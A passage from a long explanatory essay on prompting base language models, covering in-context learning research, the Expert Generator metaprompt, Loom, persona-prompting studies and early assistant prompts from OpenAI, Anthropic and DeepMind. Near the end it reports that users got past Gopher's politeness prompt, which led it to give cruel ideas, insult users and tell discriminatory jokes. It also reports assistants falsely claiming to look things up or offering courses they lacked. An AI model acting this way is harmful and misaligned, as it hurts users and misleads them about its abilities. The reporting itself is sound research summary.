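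With two possible labels, a random one is right half the time, so Min and colleagues also tried prompts in which every label was wrong. On multiple-choice tasks, GPT-J kept 97% of the benefit it got from correctly labeled examples. On classification tasks, it lost nearly 10 points but still did significantly better than with no examples.

The researchers then changed other parts of the examples to find out what the models were using. Replacing the example sentences with text from unrelated sources usually lowered scores by 3 to 16 points. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered scores by 5 to 16 points when the model had to predict the label directly. The random labels made almost no difference when the model instead scored how likely the question was after each possible label, since it then never had to produce a label.

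This pattern makes sense in the Bayesian account. A list of film reviews, each followed by "positive" or "negative", strongly suggests sentiment classification even if half the labels are wrong, because web pages rarely label reviews at random. The reviews and the set of labels supply most of the evidence about the task, and the model can already tell a good review from a bad one.

But with direct prediction, GPT-2, GPT-J and a 6.7-billion-parameter model from Meta were not significantly better than random guessing on many classification sets, even with correct labels, so wrong labels could not reduce their accuracy much. Min and colleagues point this out and give those results less weight. The multiple-choice results and the results from models that did well with correct labels are better evidence.

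### When the labels matter

*Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022), a reply published a few months later, reported cases in which labels made a large difference. On one set of hate-speech examples, GPT-J was up to 80 percentage points more accurate with correct labels than with entirely wrong ones. An average loss of two or three points over many tests can hide an extreme case like this.

Some of the 80 points could come from the model repeating the most common label rather than learning what the labels mean. Most sentences in that dataset, which came from a white supremacist forum, are not hateful, so swapping the labels makes "hate" the most common label in the prompt and usually the wrong answer. A model that mostly repeated the most common label would therefore do very well with correct labels and very badly with swapped ones, regardless of the sentences' content.

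Swapped labels are still a useful test because they contradict what the model learned in training. If the prompt labels every bad review "positive", a model that learns from the examples will start calling bad reviews positive, while a model that only recognises the task will keep calling them negative.

Jerry Wei, Tengyu Ma and colleagues ran this test on several families of models, including GPT-3 and Google's PaLM, in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023). Small models kept to the usual meanings of labels such as "positive". Large models could follow the swapped labels in the prompt, even though they had presumably learned the usual meanings more strongly.

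The researchers also replaced the labels with meaningless ones, such as "foo" for negative and "bar" for positive. A model could not have learned these pairings from its training text, so it had to use the examples. This ability, too, appeared mainly in large models. Some could also do linear classification, in which each item is a row of numbers and the rule is a boundary between two groups. The study found that instruction training strengthened both reliance on the labels' usual meanings and the capacity to learn new ones, but it strengthened the reliance more.

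The LessWrong post *Who models the models that model models* reports a similar case from GPT-3 itself, using the Iris dataset, which statistics courses use to teach classification. The task is to identify which of three species a flower belongs to from four measurements. The prompt contained lines such as "Input: 94, 47, 84, 31, output = 2". One commenter was surprised that GPT-3 managed the task, having expected it to fail because it had to combine many numbers without writing out any steps. Its performance also seemed to improve with model size. Memory alone is unlikely to explain the result, because the Iris data are widely available online but in centimetres and with the species named.

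Pan, Gao and colleagues measured recognition and learning separately in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (2023). They tested recognition by giving models examples with random labels, so that the models could only recognise the task. They tested learning by replacing the labels with abstract symbols, correctly paired with the inputs, so that the models had to learn the pairing without any hint from the labels. Small models could already recognise tasks, and greater size or more examples barely improved this. Learning was weak in small models but improved with both. A researcher who tested only small models, or used only a few examples, would have seen mostly recognition.

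Even large models use the examples in a prompt differently from the way an ordinary learning method uses its data. An ordinary method learns swapped labels as easily as the usual ones. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) compared swapped and usual labels on models including Meta's LLaMA and the open model Falcon, averaging over 100 runs. The models usually did significantly worse with swapped labels, even with the largest number of examples tested. They used the labels in the prompt, but the meanings learned in training still interfered.

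Larger context windows reduced this interference. In *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (2024), Agarwal, Singh and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro hundreds or thousands of examples. With enough of them, the model classified sentiment almost as accurately with swapped labels as with the usual ones. It also improved on a version of parity, the task on which GPT-3 had learned nothing from examples. Gemini wrote "odd" or "even" after every digit, so each step required only the previous answer and one new digit. GPT-3 had to give the final answer at once, so the two results don't conflict.

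### Order and label bias

In the formula with independent examples, their order makes no difference, because multiplying the same probabilities in another order gives the same product. With real models the order can matter enormously. Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, rearranged the same few examples and found that some orders gave nearly the best results then known, while others did no better than guessing. Larger models were not reliably less sensitive. (Four examples can be arranged in 24 ways, so a single few-shot score may depend on an arrangement that nobody chose deliberately.)

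Zhao, Wallace and colleagues found related problems in *Calibrate Before Use* (2021). GPT-3 tended to favour the label most common in the examples, the label near the end of the prompt, and words that are common in general use. VentureBeat's *Researchers propose bias fix for GPT-3 and other language models* quotes them as saying that GPT-3's accuracy is "highly unstable" without a correction.

The correction begins with an empty test item, such as "N/A", which should favour no label. Suppose GPT-3 nevertheless gives "positive" a probability of 0.7 and "negative" 0.3. If a real review then gets 0.6 and 0.4, "positive" has the higher probability, but less than it had for no review at all. Dividing each figure by its value for the empty item gives 0.86 for "positive" and 1.33 for "negative", so the corrected answer is "negative". (The figures are invented.)

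These biases complicate any test of what examples do. If a prompt with one example scores lower than a prompt with none, the example may have biased the answers towards its own label. If reordering the examples raises the score, the model hasn't learned anything more from them, since their content is the same. A fair comparison needs several orders and balanced labels, which few tests in 2020 and early 2021 had.

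EleutherAI found another kind of instability when it tried prompts written by the AI safety researcher Adam Shimi on SST, a set of film-review sentences to classify as positive or negative. Shimi had hoped that larger models would cope with a wider variety of prompts. The results did not show this:

| Model | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation across prompts |
|---|---|---|
| ada | 51.9% | 3.7 points |
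| babbage | 69.4% | 8.4 |
| curie | 67.4% | 8.1 |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | 63.0% | 5.2 |
| GPT-Neo 2.7B | 56.5% | 6.8 |

In both families a smaller model beat a larger one, and the more accurate models were generally more sensitive to the prompt. EleutherAI was more surprised to find almost no correlation between how well a prompt worked on one model and how well it worked on another. If a prompt works by resembling documents in the training text, models trained on the same or similar text should mostly do best with the same prompts. Ada's ranking of the prompts means little because its accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing, but babbage and curie scored well above that. The theory of task location can explain afterwards why a prompt worked, but it is a poor guide to which of two reasonable prompts will work better on a given model.

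### What happens inside the model

Researchers can also look for task location in the numbers a model computes as it reads the prompt. Todd, Li and colleagues did this in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023), mostly with GPT-J. They gave the model few-shot prompts for simple tasks, such as producing the opposite of a word, and recorded the output of its attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another. A few heads seemed to carry information about the task. The researchers averaged each of these heads' output over many prompts, then added the averages to get a single list of numbers, called a function vector.

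When they added this vector, a compact signal derived from examples, to GPT-J's activations during a prompt with no examples, GPT-J still tended to do the task. For instance, it would produce the opposite of the last word in an ordinary sentence. This is the most direct evidence that examples can work by locating an ability the model already has, since GPT-J could already produce antonyms and the vector only had to select that ability.

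Induction heads offer a different explanation. These attention heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy whatever followed it, so they could continue a pattern without representing the task. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025), Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads with the heads that produce function vectors by switching off each kind in 12 language models. Few-shot accuracy depended mainly on the function-vector heads, especially in the larger models. Many of these had been induction heads earlier in training, so induction may be a step towards the function-vector mechanism.

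Neither study settles what happens when the labels are "foo" and "bar". A function vector might still represent the task, but the model would first have to infer from the examples what each label means.

### How much of the 2021 claim survives

Reynolds and McDonell wrote that "in these cases", where a prompt without examples did better, examples locate a task the model has already learned. That narrow claim has held up for translation and probably for most classification tasks with familiar labels. The claim was wrong as a general account of few-shot prompts, because large models can learn from examples a pairing that appears nowhere in their training.

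Model size matters as much as the kind of task. Reynolds and McDonell ran their translation test on babbage and curie, which were far smaller than davinci. In later tests, small models mostly recognised tasks and learned little from the labels, so their conclusion may describe those two engines better than it describes davinci. The boundary between small and large models is not sharp, though. GPT-J was about as large as curie, and its hate-speech score still depended heavily on the labels.

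The difference between locating and learning is also partly one of degree. A label chosen from two options carries at most one bit of information, so 16 labels can single out at most one of 65,536 equally likely rules. A model that can already judge reviews needs only one bit to learn that "foo" means negative. Finding a boundary between groups of numbers requires choosing among far more possibilities, with little help from training. A Bayesian could describe both as locating a rule, but the examples supply much more of the answer in the second case.

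Sorting doesn't fit easily anywhere on this scale, since the examples made davinci-002 worse at something it could already do.

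## Prompts that invent an author: the Expert Generator and branching stories

The label "English:" can get GPT-3 to translate because the task is familiar and the result is easy to recognise. Open-ended questions, such as what humanity should do about powerful AI, have no such label. For these, Reynolds and McDonell wrote a very short science-fiction story about a machine, the Expert Generator, that finds the person best qualified to answer a question and simulates them. Given this story as a prompt, GPT-3 chooses the person and writes what they say.

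### How the story works

The Expert Generator is a metaprompt, so the same story fits around any question. The template supplies most of the text and leaves three gaps for GPT-3:

| Part of the story | Who writes it |
|---|---|
| The question, in quotation marks | The user |
| The narrator enters the question into the machine, which can simulate anyone, living or dead, real or fictional. For this question, the expert must be... | Template |
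| The kind of person needed | GPT-3 |
| The machine beeps and displays a name | Template |
| The name | GPT-3 |
| The narrator addresses the expert by name and repeats the question | Template |
| The rest of the scene | GPT-3 |

GPT-3 has to describe the expert before naming one. Once the story says that the expert must have studied the sky, a scientist's name becomes more likely, much as written reasoning can make a right answer more likely. The fixed passages between the gaps also return the text to the question if GPT-3's output drifts off topic.

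### Sagan, Musk and von Neumann

When asked why the sky is blue, GPT-3 chose the astronomer Carl Sagan as the expert. In the story, Sagan said the cause was Rayleigh scattering, and when the narrator asked what that was, he explained that gas molecules in the air scatter blue light the most. This explanation is correct, but it is also one of the best known in popular science, so GPT-3 could probably have given it without the story.

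The question in the paper's example is how to ensure that artificial general intelligence is aligned, meaning that it does what people intend. In GPT-3's continuation, the expert must be someone who has thought a lot about the problem, and turns out to be Elon Musk. The narrator, who expected a philosopher or a computer scientist, is surprised and lists Musk's companies and positions. The list wrongly describes Musk as the founder of the Future of Life Institute, which he helped to fund. The example ends with the narrator asking the question, before the expert answers.

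In another run, Musk does reply, saying that humankind must merge with AI by uploading everyone's consciousness into it. The narrator asks whether this would end individual consciousness, and Musk says it would. His answer is recognisably based on the real Musk's public remarks about merging with machines, but a good imitation of him doesn't guarantee good advice. GPT-3 could not check who was best qualified, and probably picked a name that often appears near the subject on the web.

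The third question was "If f(x) = x*x, what is f(f(3))?", which GPT-3 had failed to answer correctly with the step-by-step prompts. This time GPT-3 named John von Neumann, a mathematician famous for fast mental arithmetic, as the expert. When the narrator asked the question, "Von Neumann stared at me silently." The narrator said it was easy enough for a child. Von Neumann stared twice more, and the output broke off in the middle of the narrator's next outburst.

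This is a plausible continuation of a story in which someone summons a dead genius with a strange machine, but it doesn't give the user the answer, 81. With the step-by-step prompts, GPT-3 had attempted the problem, although it got 27. Here it made no attempt, just as it had continued a translation prompt with another French sentence instead of translating. The run is therefore no evidence about whether GPT-3 could have found the answer.

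The template allowed von Neumann to either answer or stay silent. Ending it with "Von Neumann replied at once" and an opening quotation mark would have made silence very unlikely, though GPT-3 might still have had him give a wrong answer, such as 27.

### A mixture of writers

Reynolds and McDonell explain such failures by the fact that GPT-3 spreads probability over all the ways anyone might have continued a prompt. They describe this as a "superposition of authors". The formula for choosing among tasks applies here too, with kinds of writer in place of tasks. This doesn't mean that each completion is a blend. Suppose that after the bare question "Why is the sky blue?" the next text is a list of similar questions with probability 0.5, an explanation with 0.3 and a joke with 0.2. About three in ten completions will then be explanations, and the others won't explain anything. If the user adds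 a line that is ten times as likely before an explanation as before a list or a joke, the probability of an explanation rises to 0.81. (These figures are invented.)

To rule out unwanted continuations, a prompt must therefore make it unlikely that its writer is someone who would produce them. The Expert Generator made GPT-3 unlikely to write a list of exam questions, but the prompt could still have been the work of a novelist, who might have the expert refuse to talk.

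GPT-3's own output also changes which writers could plausibly have produced the text. In *Janus' GPT Wrangling*, Scott Alexander reports an observation by janus, who ran the list-sorting test. If GPT-3 mistakenly has a character in a Victorian story take out a mobile phone, the text that follows must fit a writer who would include one, and that writer is probably describing a dream or a simulation. The characters may then start to discuss whether their world is real.

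Later research supports the idea that models distinguish between kinds of writer. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, propose that training text lets a model separate truthful writers from untruthful ones. They could predict from a model's internal activity whether an answer would be truthful before the model generated it. Fine-tuning on one set of facts also made a model more truthful on other topics, which would be surprising if it had only memorised those facts.

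*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes a more direct way to narrow the mixture. For most of training, the researchers put each document's source, such as its web address, before the text. Including a suitable address in the prompt then improved the model's performance on tasks. Sabeti's line about fanfiction.net had given GPT-3 a similar clue in 2020, though GPT-3's training was not designed for this.

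### Borrowing a person or a scene

Reynolds and McDonell call the general technique specification by proxy. The user names a character or a familiar situation that already has the desired qualities, instead of listing them. For a moral question, they suggest naming Mahatma Gandhi, Ayn Rand or Eliezer Yudkowsky. Each name brings a set of biases and assumptions that would take paragraphs to describe.

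A prompt can also set a scene that implies how GPT-3 should respond. Suppose a user wants GPT-3 to be thorough, explain things simply and point out mistakes. If the prompt states these three wishes directly, the result may be a comic dialogue in which the other speaker always says the user is wrong and grows more and more exasperated. A conversation between a teacher and a student implies all three wishes, and is more likely to stay on course because GPT-3's training data contains many such conversations.

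The same prompt can be a proxy or a direct request, depending on its purpose. Branwen's prompt for a Tolkien parody was a direct request if he wanted writing like Tolkien's, and a proxy if he only wanted high fantasy.

The drawback is that a proxy brings everything associated with it. A user who picks Musk for his interest in AI also gets talk of uploading. GPT-3's version of Gandhi comes from text by, about and in imitation of him, so it may be closer to the popular image than to the man.

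To use this technique, a person has to imagine a writer and predict what that writer would do. Reynolds and McDonell distinguish this from treating GPT-3 itself as a person. They say that, unlike a person, GPT-3 makes predictions that cover many possible authors and can do little reasoning between one token and the next.

Both differences matter for the von Neumann story. The real von Neumann could have worked out 81 in his head before speaking, but GPT-3 had only its usual single pass per token, whoever the speaker was supposed to be. A famous name in the prompt can bring out an ability the model has, but can't supply one it lacks. A novelist might write the first silent stare, but would be unlikely to keep repeating it. Base models often fall into such loops when a prompt is unusual or the temperature is low.

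### Every prompt as the start of a tree

Reynolds and McDonell's second paper from the same month, *Multiversal views on language models* (2021), describes a language model as a generator of many possible worlds. The paper compares the model to the physicist Hugh Everett's interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible outcome of a measurement happens in its own branch of reality. A prompt likewise has many possible continuations, and each sample follows one of them.

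A prompt's possible continuations form a tree, with the prompt as its trunk and a possible fork at every token. The whole tree is too large to draw, since GPT-3's vocabulary allows about 2.5 billion sequences of just two tokens. Loom, a writing tool that janus developed, displays the part a user has explored. The user can generate several continuations at any point, pick one, and later return to an earlier passage to start another branch. Unlike an ordinary editor, which keeps one version of the story, Loom also keeps the alternatives and shows them next to it.

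Reynolds and McDonell distinguish two kinds of uncertainty in a story. "Dynamic multiplicity" is uncertainty about what happens next. If Anna finds a letter on the doormat, she might open it or burn it. "Interpretational multiplicity" is uncertainty about what is already the case. The letter might be from her sister or from a blackmailer, and the text so far fits both. (The example is invented.)

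When a base model begins the story, the sender of the letter may still be undetermined, whereas a human author may have chosen the sender before writing the first line. If one branch mentions the sister's handwriting, she is the sender in that branch, but the sender can be the blackmailer in a neighbouring one. The identity of the text's author is uncertain in the same way. When GPT-3 began the von Neumann scene, the text could still have become either a science lesson or a comedy.

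### Where to branch

The simplest way to grow a tree automatically is to make, say, three branches every 20 tokens. This works badly because the number of sensible continuations varies through a text. After "Once upon a", nearly all the probability is on "time", and forcing two other words produces nonsense. At other points, three branches leave out most of the interesting possibilities.

The adaptive method in *Multiversal views on language models* decides how many branches to make by sampling different tokens until the model's combined probability for them reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 0.75, "Once upon a" gets a single branch if "time" has a probability of 0.99. After "The cat sat on the", suppose "mat" has a probability of 0.5, "floor" 0.3 and "roof" 0.2. If the software draws "mat" and "floor", it stops at 0.8 with two branches. If it draws "roof" first, it needs all three.

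This method measures uncertainty about words, which is only a rough guide to uncertainty about the story. A choice between "big" and "large" creates two branches that may lead to the same story. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) makes the question testable by asking whether replacing one token with another likely one changes the outcome of the later text. In its example, Billy wakes up either in a hotel or in a spaceship. The paper also considers less obvious forks, where a choice between "a" and "the" might lead to a different kind of story. If such forks exist, the outcome may be determined during sampling rather than in advance.

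### What the multiverse adds, and who writes the story

The quantum comparison doesn't predict anything about GPT-3 that ordinary probability doesn't. Any process that chooses repeatedly among weighted options produces a tree, including a chess program choosing moves, and few people would find it useful to call that tree a multiverse. Branches of text also can't interfere with one another as quantum branches can, and a continuation that nobody samples is never computed. The multiverse is easier to defend as an idea for a tool, because someone who thinks of a completion as one branch among many has a reason to keep the others.

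The evidence for the tool is also thin. Reynolds and McDonell report the impressions of five test users, which can help improve an interface but can't show that the tool leads to better stories than an ordinary editor would. The paper also raises the problem of passive curation, in which a user slips into choosing among the model's branches and contributes little writing.

The person choosing among the branches still contributes a lot to the story. Alexander quotes one written with Loom, in which a professor from a Harry Potter fan fiction explains magical books that contain every version of their own plot. The professor seems to be describing GPT-3. Alexander calls this a "rigged demo" because janus spent a long time choosing among branches and picked a favourite, and Alexander then quoted the best parts of it.

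This selection can greatly improve the odds of getting a good story. Suppose a third of GPT-3's passages are good enough, independently of each other, and a story needs 40 of them. Without selection, GPT-3 would produce 40 good passages in a row about once in 12 quintillion attempts. A person who replaces each bad passage before going on needs only about 120 samples. The finished story is evidence that GPT-3 can write each passage, but the person deserves much of the credit for its direction.

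In *language ex machina*, janus writes that exploring that essay's branches helped form ideas behind the 2022 essay "Simulators".

### Does naming an expert make answers more accurate?

Naming an expert changes the style of an answer much more reliably than its accuracy. For the original GPT-3, the closest controlled test is *TruthfulQA*, where davinci answered the questions with the Professor Smith prompt and five alternatives:

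| Introduction | True | True and informative |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions and answers | 20.4% | 18.2% |
| The same, as answers by a careful Professor Smith | 58.1% | 21.4% |
| None | 28.9% | 23.4% |
| A chat between two strangers | 47.5% | 23.3% |
| A blog post by "Alex9137" | 35.7% | 24.0% |
| Answers by a conspiracy theorist | 12.5% | 10.9% |

Professor Smith's high score in the first column came mainly from declining to comment. In the second, the professor did no better than an anonymous blogger, and the difference between them is small enough to be chance. The conspiracy theorist did much worse than everyone else. A bad author could therefore make GPT-3 less accurate, but a good one didn't make it much more accurate. (The first row is artificially low, because the researchers had filtered the questions with that prompt.)

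Later studies mostly tested instruction-trained models, which already tend to answer questions competently. Naming an expert in the prompt therefore has less room to improve their answers than those of a base model, which might not answer at all. Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023) tested 162 roles on 2,410 factual multiple-choice questions in *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, using models from four families. None of the roles did significantly better than using no role, and some did worse. Roles that matched the subject did slightly better than others.

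Telling a model that it is an expert can make its answers less accurate. Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, found that a short expert description lowered accuracy on a broad multiple-choice exam from 71.6% to 68.0%, and a long one lowered it to 66.3%. In one example, a small model correctly gave the probability of rolling at least 3 with two dice as 35/36, but when told to be a mathematician, it added 3 and 6 and got the wrong answer. Expert descriptions did improve writing and the extraction of information, and a "Safety Monitor" role made models refuse more harmful requests. Hu and colleagues suggest that the description makes a model follow instructions more closely and recall facts less well, but this is a guess.

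The Expert Generator depended on choosing the right person for each question, and a fixed list of roles is a weak test of that. Zheng and colleagues found that accuracy rose considerably when they chose the best role for each question after seeing the results. But with 162 attempts at a multiple-choice question, some role will often be right by luck. When they tried to predict the best role in advance, their methods often did no better than picking one at random.

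Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Personas*, report the best results for tailored experts. They had a language model invent an expert for each question, such as one in Minoan civilization, and tested nine models on 27 tasks. Experts with a focused or very narrow speciality improved accuracy significantly on average, while general experts did not. The gains were uneven and small, about 0.8 percentage points for each step towards a narrower speciality. With the narrowest experts, Gemma-2-27b did worse on 22% of tasks, twice as many as it improved on. Irrelevant biographical details, such as a name or a favourite colour, had larger effects and could lower scores by almost 30 points in the worst case.

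In the nearest modern equivalent of the Expert Generator, software shortlists expert roles for a question and a language model picks one. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this method on 1,140 open-ended questions, with a second language model scoring the answers out of five. Compared with using no role, the chosen expert raised the score for depth from 3.64 to 3.92, lowered clarity from 4.90 to 4.55, and barely changed accuracy (4.05 to 4.01). Expert roles helped slightly with requests for advice, especially in medicine and psychology, but made explanations of how things work worse overall. All the answers came from one small model, GPT-4o mini, and an AI judge may score technical vocabulary as depth. Still, the results suggest that a question like why the sky is blue is better asked without an expert role.

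## The AI assistant as a character written in a prompt

When GPT-3 named Carl Sagan or Elon Musk as an expert, it could draw on a great deal of training text about them. OpenAI's preset for chatting with GPT-3 used a character with no name or history, "an AI assistant". In December 2021, researchers at Anthropic and DeepMind described longer prompts of the same kind for their own base models.

### OpenAI's chat preset

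The preset began by introducing a conversation with an AI assistant that was "helpful, creative, clever, and very friendly". In the sample exchange that followed, a speaker labelled "Human" said hello and asked who the other was, and a speaker labelled "AI" answered that it was an AI created by OpenAI and offered to help. The user typed a message after the next "Human" label, and GPT-3 continued the text after the next "AI" label. In Reynolds and McDonell's terms, describing the assistant as a character was specification by proxy.

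The description and the sample exchange set the assistant's manner. Araoz (2020), in a collection of GPT-3 prompts, changed "helpful" to "sassy" and "very friendly" to "very funny". In this version, the AI answers the greeting by asking what it's like to be made of old flesh and bones. Araoz changed the adjectives and the sample reply together and printed no results, so the variant doesn't show the effect of either one alone. Without the description and the sample exchange, the prompt would have left open what sort of AI was speaking, and many AIs that talk to humans in print are science fiction characters.

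Speaker labels in a prompt made it likely that a reply came next. In *Scaling Language Models*, Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues (2021) gave DeepMind's base model Gopher only the question "What am I thinking?" One completion was about lying awake on a Friday night, another was about films to see after the Golden Globes, and a third was a list of further questions. When the text instead showed labelled speakers taking turns, Gopher almost always kept to that format.

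A base model keeps writing after the assistant has answered. The human's next line is the obvious continuation, so the model writes that, then another reply, and so on. To prevent this, users set a stop sequence, a string that makes the software end the completion as soon as the model generates it. In a chat, the label that opens the human's turn works well.

*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) reports that invented human lines distorted an experiment. The researchers were measuring the toxicity of their models' text, and the models kept adding thanks from an imaginary user, such as "This looks great!" These polite lines lowered the toxicity scores more than the prompts being tested did. The researchers had to block the human's label to get a usable measurement.

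Even with all four parts in place, GPT-3 had to make up most of the assistant. In Finxter's *A Chat Conversation with OpenAI About Teaching, Programming, and Life*, the user mentions wanting to teach people to code. The AI recommends its own study guides, offers a personalised lesson plan, and claims to have a vast library of courses from top universities, but none of these existed. A friendly tutor might well have such things, and the preset didn't specify what this assistant could do. It also didn't include a way to admit ignorance, such as the "Unknown" response in OpenAI's question-answering preset.

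### Anthropic's fourteen conversations

Askell and colleagues at Anthropic wanted an assistant that was "helpful, honest, and harmless", and they tried a prompt before any further training. The group included Tom Brown and Ben Mann, the GPT-3 paper's first two authors. The prompt was 4,600 words long and contained 14 invented conversations. Two of the researchers had written it without much planning, before the group had devised any tests. It took up about four fifths of the 8,192-token context window of Anthropic's models and would not have fitted in GPT-3's.

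The full text, which jareddk posted in *HHH Prompt used for instilling helpful, honest behavior in language models*, introduces an AI that is "humble-but-knowledgeable" and doesn't let caution get too much in the way of being useful. In the conversations, the assistant explains why cooks salt pasta water, helps with nested Python dictionaries and asks sensible questions about a tingling hand. When someone asks about Bangladesh's election of June 1996, the assistant first recommends Wikipedia because its memory is "a bit hazy". When pressed, it gives the exact number of seats the winning party won and asks the human to check.

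That answer also shows a weakness of the method. The people who wrote it could look up the result and then add the hedge, but a model that imitates the conversation can copy the hedging without being able to tell when its own memory is poor. Askell and colleagues worried about this, and wanted the model to be honest about its actual abilities rather than imitate someone who seems honest while implying, for example, that it can book a flight.

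For their main test they wrote about 200 questions, each with a better and a worse reply, and checked which one the model favoured. They didn't simply compare the probabilities of the replies, because a long reply has a low probability however good it is. For a question $q$ and a reply $a$, they calculated

$$I(a,q) = \log \frac{P(a \mid q)}{P(a)}$$

which measures how much more likely the question makes the reply. Suppose "I'm not sure" has a probability of 0.001 with or without the question. Its score is zero. A detailed answer might have a probability of $10^{-40}$ after the question and $10^{-50}$ without it, which gives a score of about 23 in natural logarithms. (These figures are invented.)

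Larger models scored higher even without a prompt, and the prompt both raised the scores and made them rise faster with model size. It also improved choices on the questions about harm, although none of the 14 conversations shows the assistant refusing a dangerous request. That improvement apparently came from the rest of the character, perhaps because polite and careful people in the training text seldom agree to such requests. The researchers acknowledged that the test was limited because they had not tried to separate good character from general ability. The models scored best on honesty, yet they still made things up in conversation.

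The results for toxicity and programming are harder to interpret. Anthropic's larger models produced more toxic text than its smaller ones without the prompt, but the trend reversed when the prompt was added. However, the researchers also reworded the task for the prompted models to have the human ask for help finishing a sentence in a non-toxic way, while the unprompted models got only the beginning of the sentence. Some of the improvement may have come from that request and not from the assistant's character.

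When the task was to write Python functions, the prompt made small models worse and the two largest, with 13 and 52 billion parameters, better. The wording changed here too, so that the assistant's reply began with a claim that it had tested the function and knew it was correct. The claim was false, which was odd for an assistant meant to be honest, but it could well have made correct code more likely, much as calling the French translator "masterful" may have made good translations more likely.

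Contractors also talked to the models and chose between pairs of replies about 6,000 times. They usually preferred the larger model, although the 52-billion-parameter version won only 55% of its comparisons with the 13-billion one. Askell and colleagues attributed the narrow margin to the contractors' brief instructions and incentive to work quickly. When the researchers cut the prompt to a single conversation, the 13-billion-parameter model won 44% of comparisons against the same model with the full prompt, and the 52-billion one won 47%. The other 13 conversations had added rather little, as one would expect if they mostly showed the models which kind of text to continue.

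### Training the prompt into the weights

A 4,600-word prompt is expensive to process and leaves little room for the user's conversation. Askell and colleagues therefore trained a model to behave without the prompt as the original did with it. They called this context distillation. If $C$ is the prompt, $X$ is ordinary text, $p_0$ is the original model and $p_\theta$ is the model in training, the loss to minimise is

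$$L(\theta) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_0(X \mid C)\,\|\,p_\theta(X)\big)$$

The KL divergence on the right measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. For a single token it is

$$\sum_i p_i \ln \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of option $i$ with the prompt and $q_i$ its probability without. Suppose that, after some question, the prompted model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.6, "No" 0.1 and everything else 0.3, while the model in training gives them 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. The divergence is about 0.38. It falls to zero only when the two sets of figures are the same, so training moves the second set towards the first.

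The researchers put the prompt in front of many pieces of text, half from the general training data and half from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. They ran the 52-billion-parameter model on these and saved its 50 most likely choices for each token, with their log probabilities. Then they trained models of every size to match those probabilities without seeing the prompt. The smaller models therefore learned to imitate both the effect of the prompt and a larger model.

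Fine-tuning the model on the 14 conversations themselves would be simpler than distillation, but it would have a different effect. Askell and colleagues illustrated this with counting. A model with the numbers from 1 to 63 in its prompt predicts 64 next. A model fine-tuned on the same numbers did not predict 64 as its first output, however long they trained it, because it had learned that such lists exist, not that one had just appeared in its prompt. Similarly, fine-tuning on the 14 conversations makes the model more likely to produce further talk of salted pasta water, while distillation teaches it to predict what should come after all 14.

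The distilled models did about as well as the prompted ones on many of the tests, but not all. Contractors slightly preferred the prompted originals, choosing the distilled version 46% of the time at both sizes. Users of a distilled model also can't see the text that gave the assistant its character, whereas users of the chat preset could read the adjectives and change them, as Araoz did.

### DeepMind's prompt for Gopher

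DeepMind's Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, had a window of 2,048 tokens, so its prompt had to be much shorter than Anthropic's, at about 800 tokens. The prompt describes an assistant, also called Gopher, that is "respectful, polite and inclusive" and always tells the truth. In the sample conversation, it declines to give political opinions, answers "I'm a genius!" when asked how clever it is, asks the user to rephrase a string of random letters, and recommends seeing a doctor about a tingling leg.

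To measure toxicity, Rae and colleagues gave the prompted models 2,000 questions, some polite and some offensive, and sampled 25 replies to each. Without the prompt, DeepMind's larger models had continued toxic text more toxically than its smaller ones. With the prompt, toxicity mostly fell slightly as model size increased, except after the most offensive questions. The comparison isn't exact, because the prompted test needed questions and the unprompted test used other texts. But Anthropic had found much the same trend with other models and another toxicity detector, so it's unlikely that both results are artifacts of the method.

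Users could easily get past the assistant's politeness. In one conversation, a user asked about making someone's life hell, and Gopher responded with concern and suggested a psychologist. In another, it objected at first but gave two cruel ideas after the user said it was OK just this once. Other researchers used Gopher itself to generate hostile questions and got the assistant to insult users and recite discriminatory jokes. Its replies sometimes began by citing the rule they went on to break: "[Ignoring your request to not discuss political, social, and religious issues.]"

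The prompt didn't make Gopher truthful either. It named Naomi Osaka as winner of the women's US Open in 2021, when Emma Raducanu won, and gave the value of $e^{i\pi} + 1$ as 2 instead of 0. When the user asked whether it had any uncertainty about its answers so far, it replied, "No." A genius who always tells the truth would talk this way, but Rae and colleagues didn't test whether a humbler description would have helped. In a conversation about Prague, Gopher twice offered to look something up and then answered as if it had, though it had no means of looking anything up.

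DeepMind also fine-tuned a version of Gopher on about 5 billion tokens of dialogue, mostly interviews from the web. In 1,400 comparisons with the Gopher that was only prompted, people chose the fine-tuned model's replies half the time, with a margin of four percentage points. Rae and colleagues were surprised that so much training made no difference. But the fine-tuned model was also given the 800-token prompt, so the result shows only that the interviews added nothing to the prompt. A model can learn the format of a conversation from interviews, but Gopher already followed that format, and interviews contain little about how an AI assistant should behave.

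### From prompts to ChatGPT

The training that did change the assistant used people's judgments of its replies. When Anthropic's contractors picked the better of two replies, their choices also became training data. A second model learns to predict such choices, and reinforcement learning then makes the assistant more likely to write replies that the second model scores highly. OpenAI trained its instruction-following versions of GPT-3 this way, after first fine-tuning them on answers people wrote. It used the same approach for ChatGPT, released in November 2022.

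The labelled transcript is still in use. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) explains that Anthropic puts a user's message into the human's turn of a dialogue and has the model generate the assistant's turn. The assistant's manner now comes mainly from the developers' training instead of the long list of sample conversations.

### A character that did not exist

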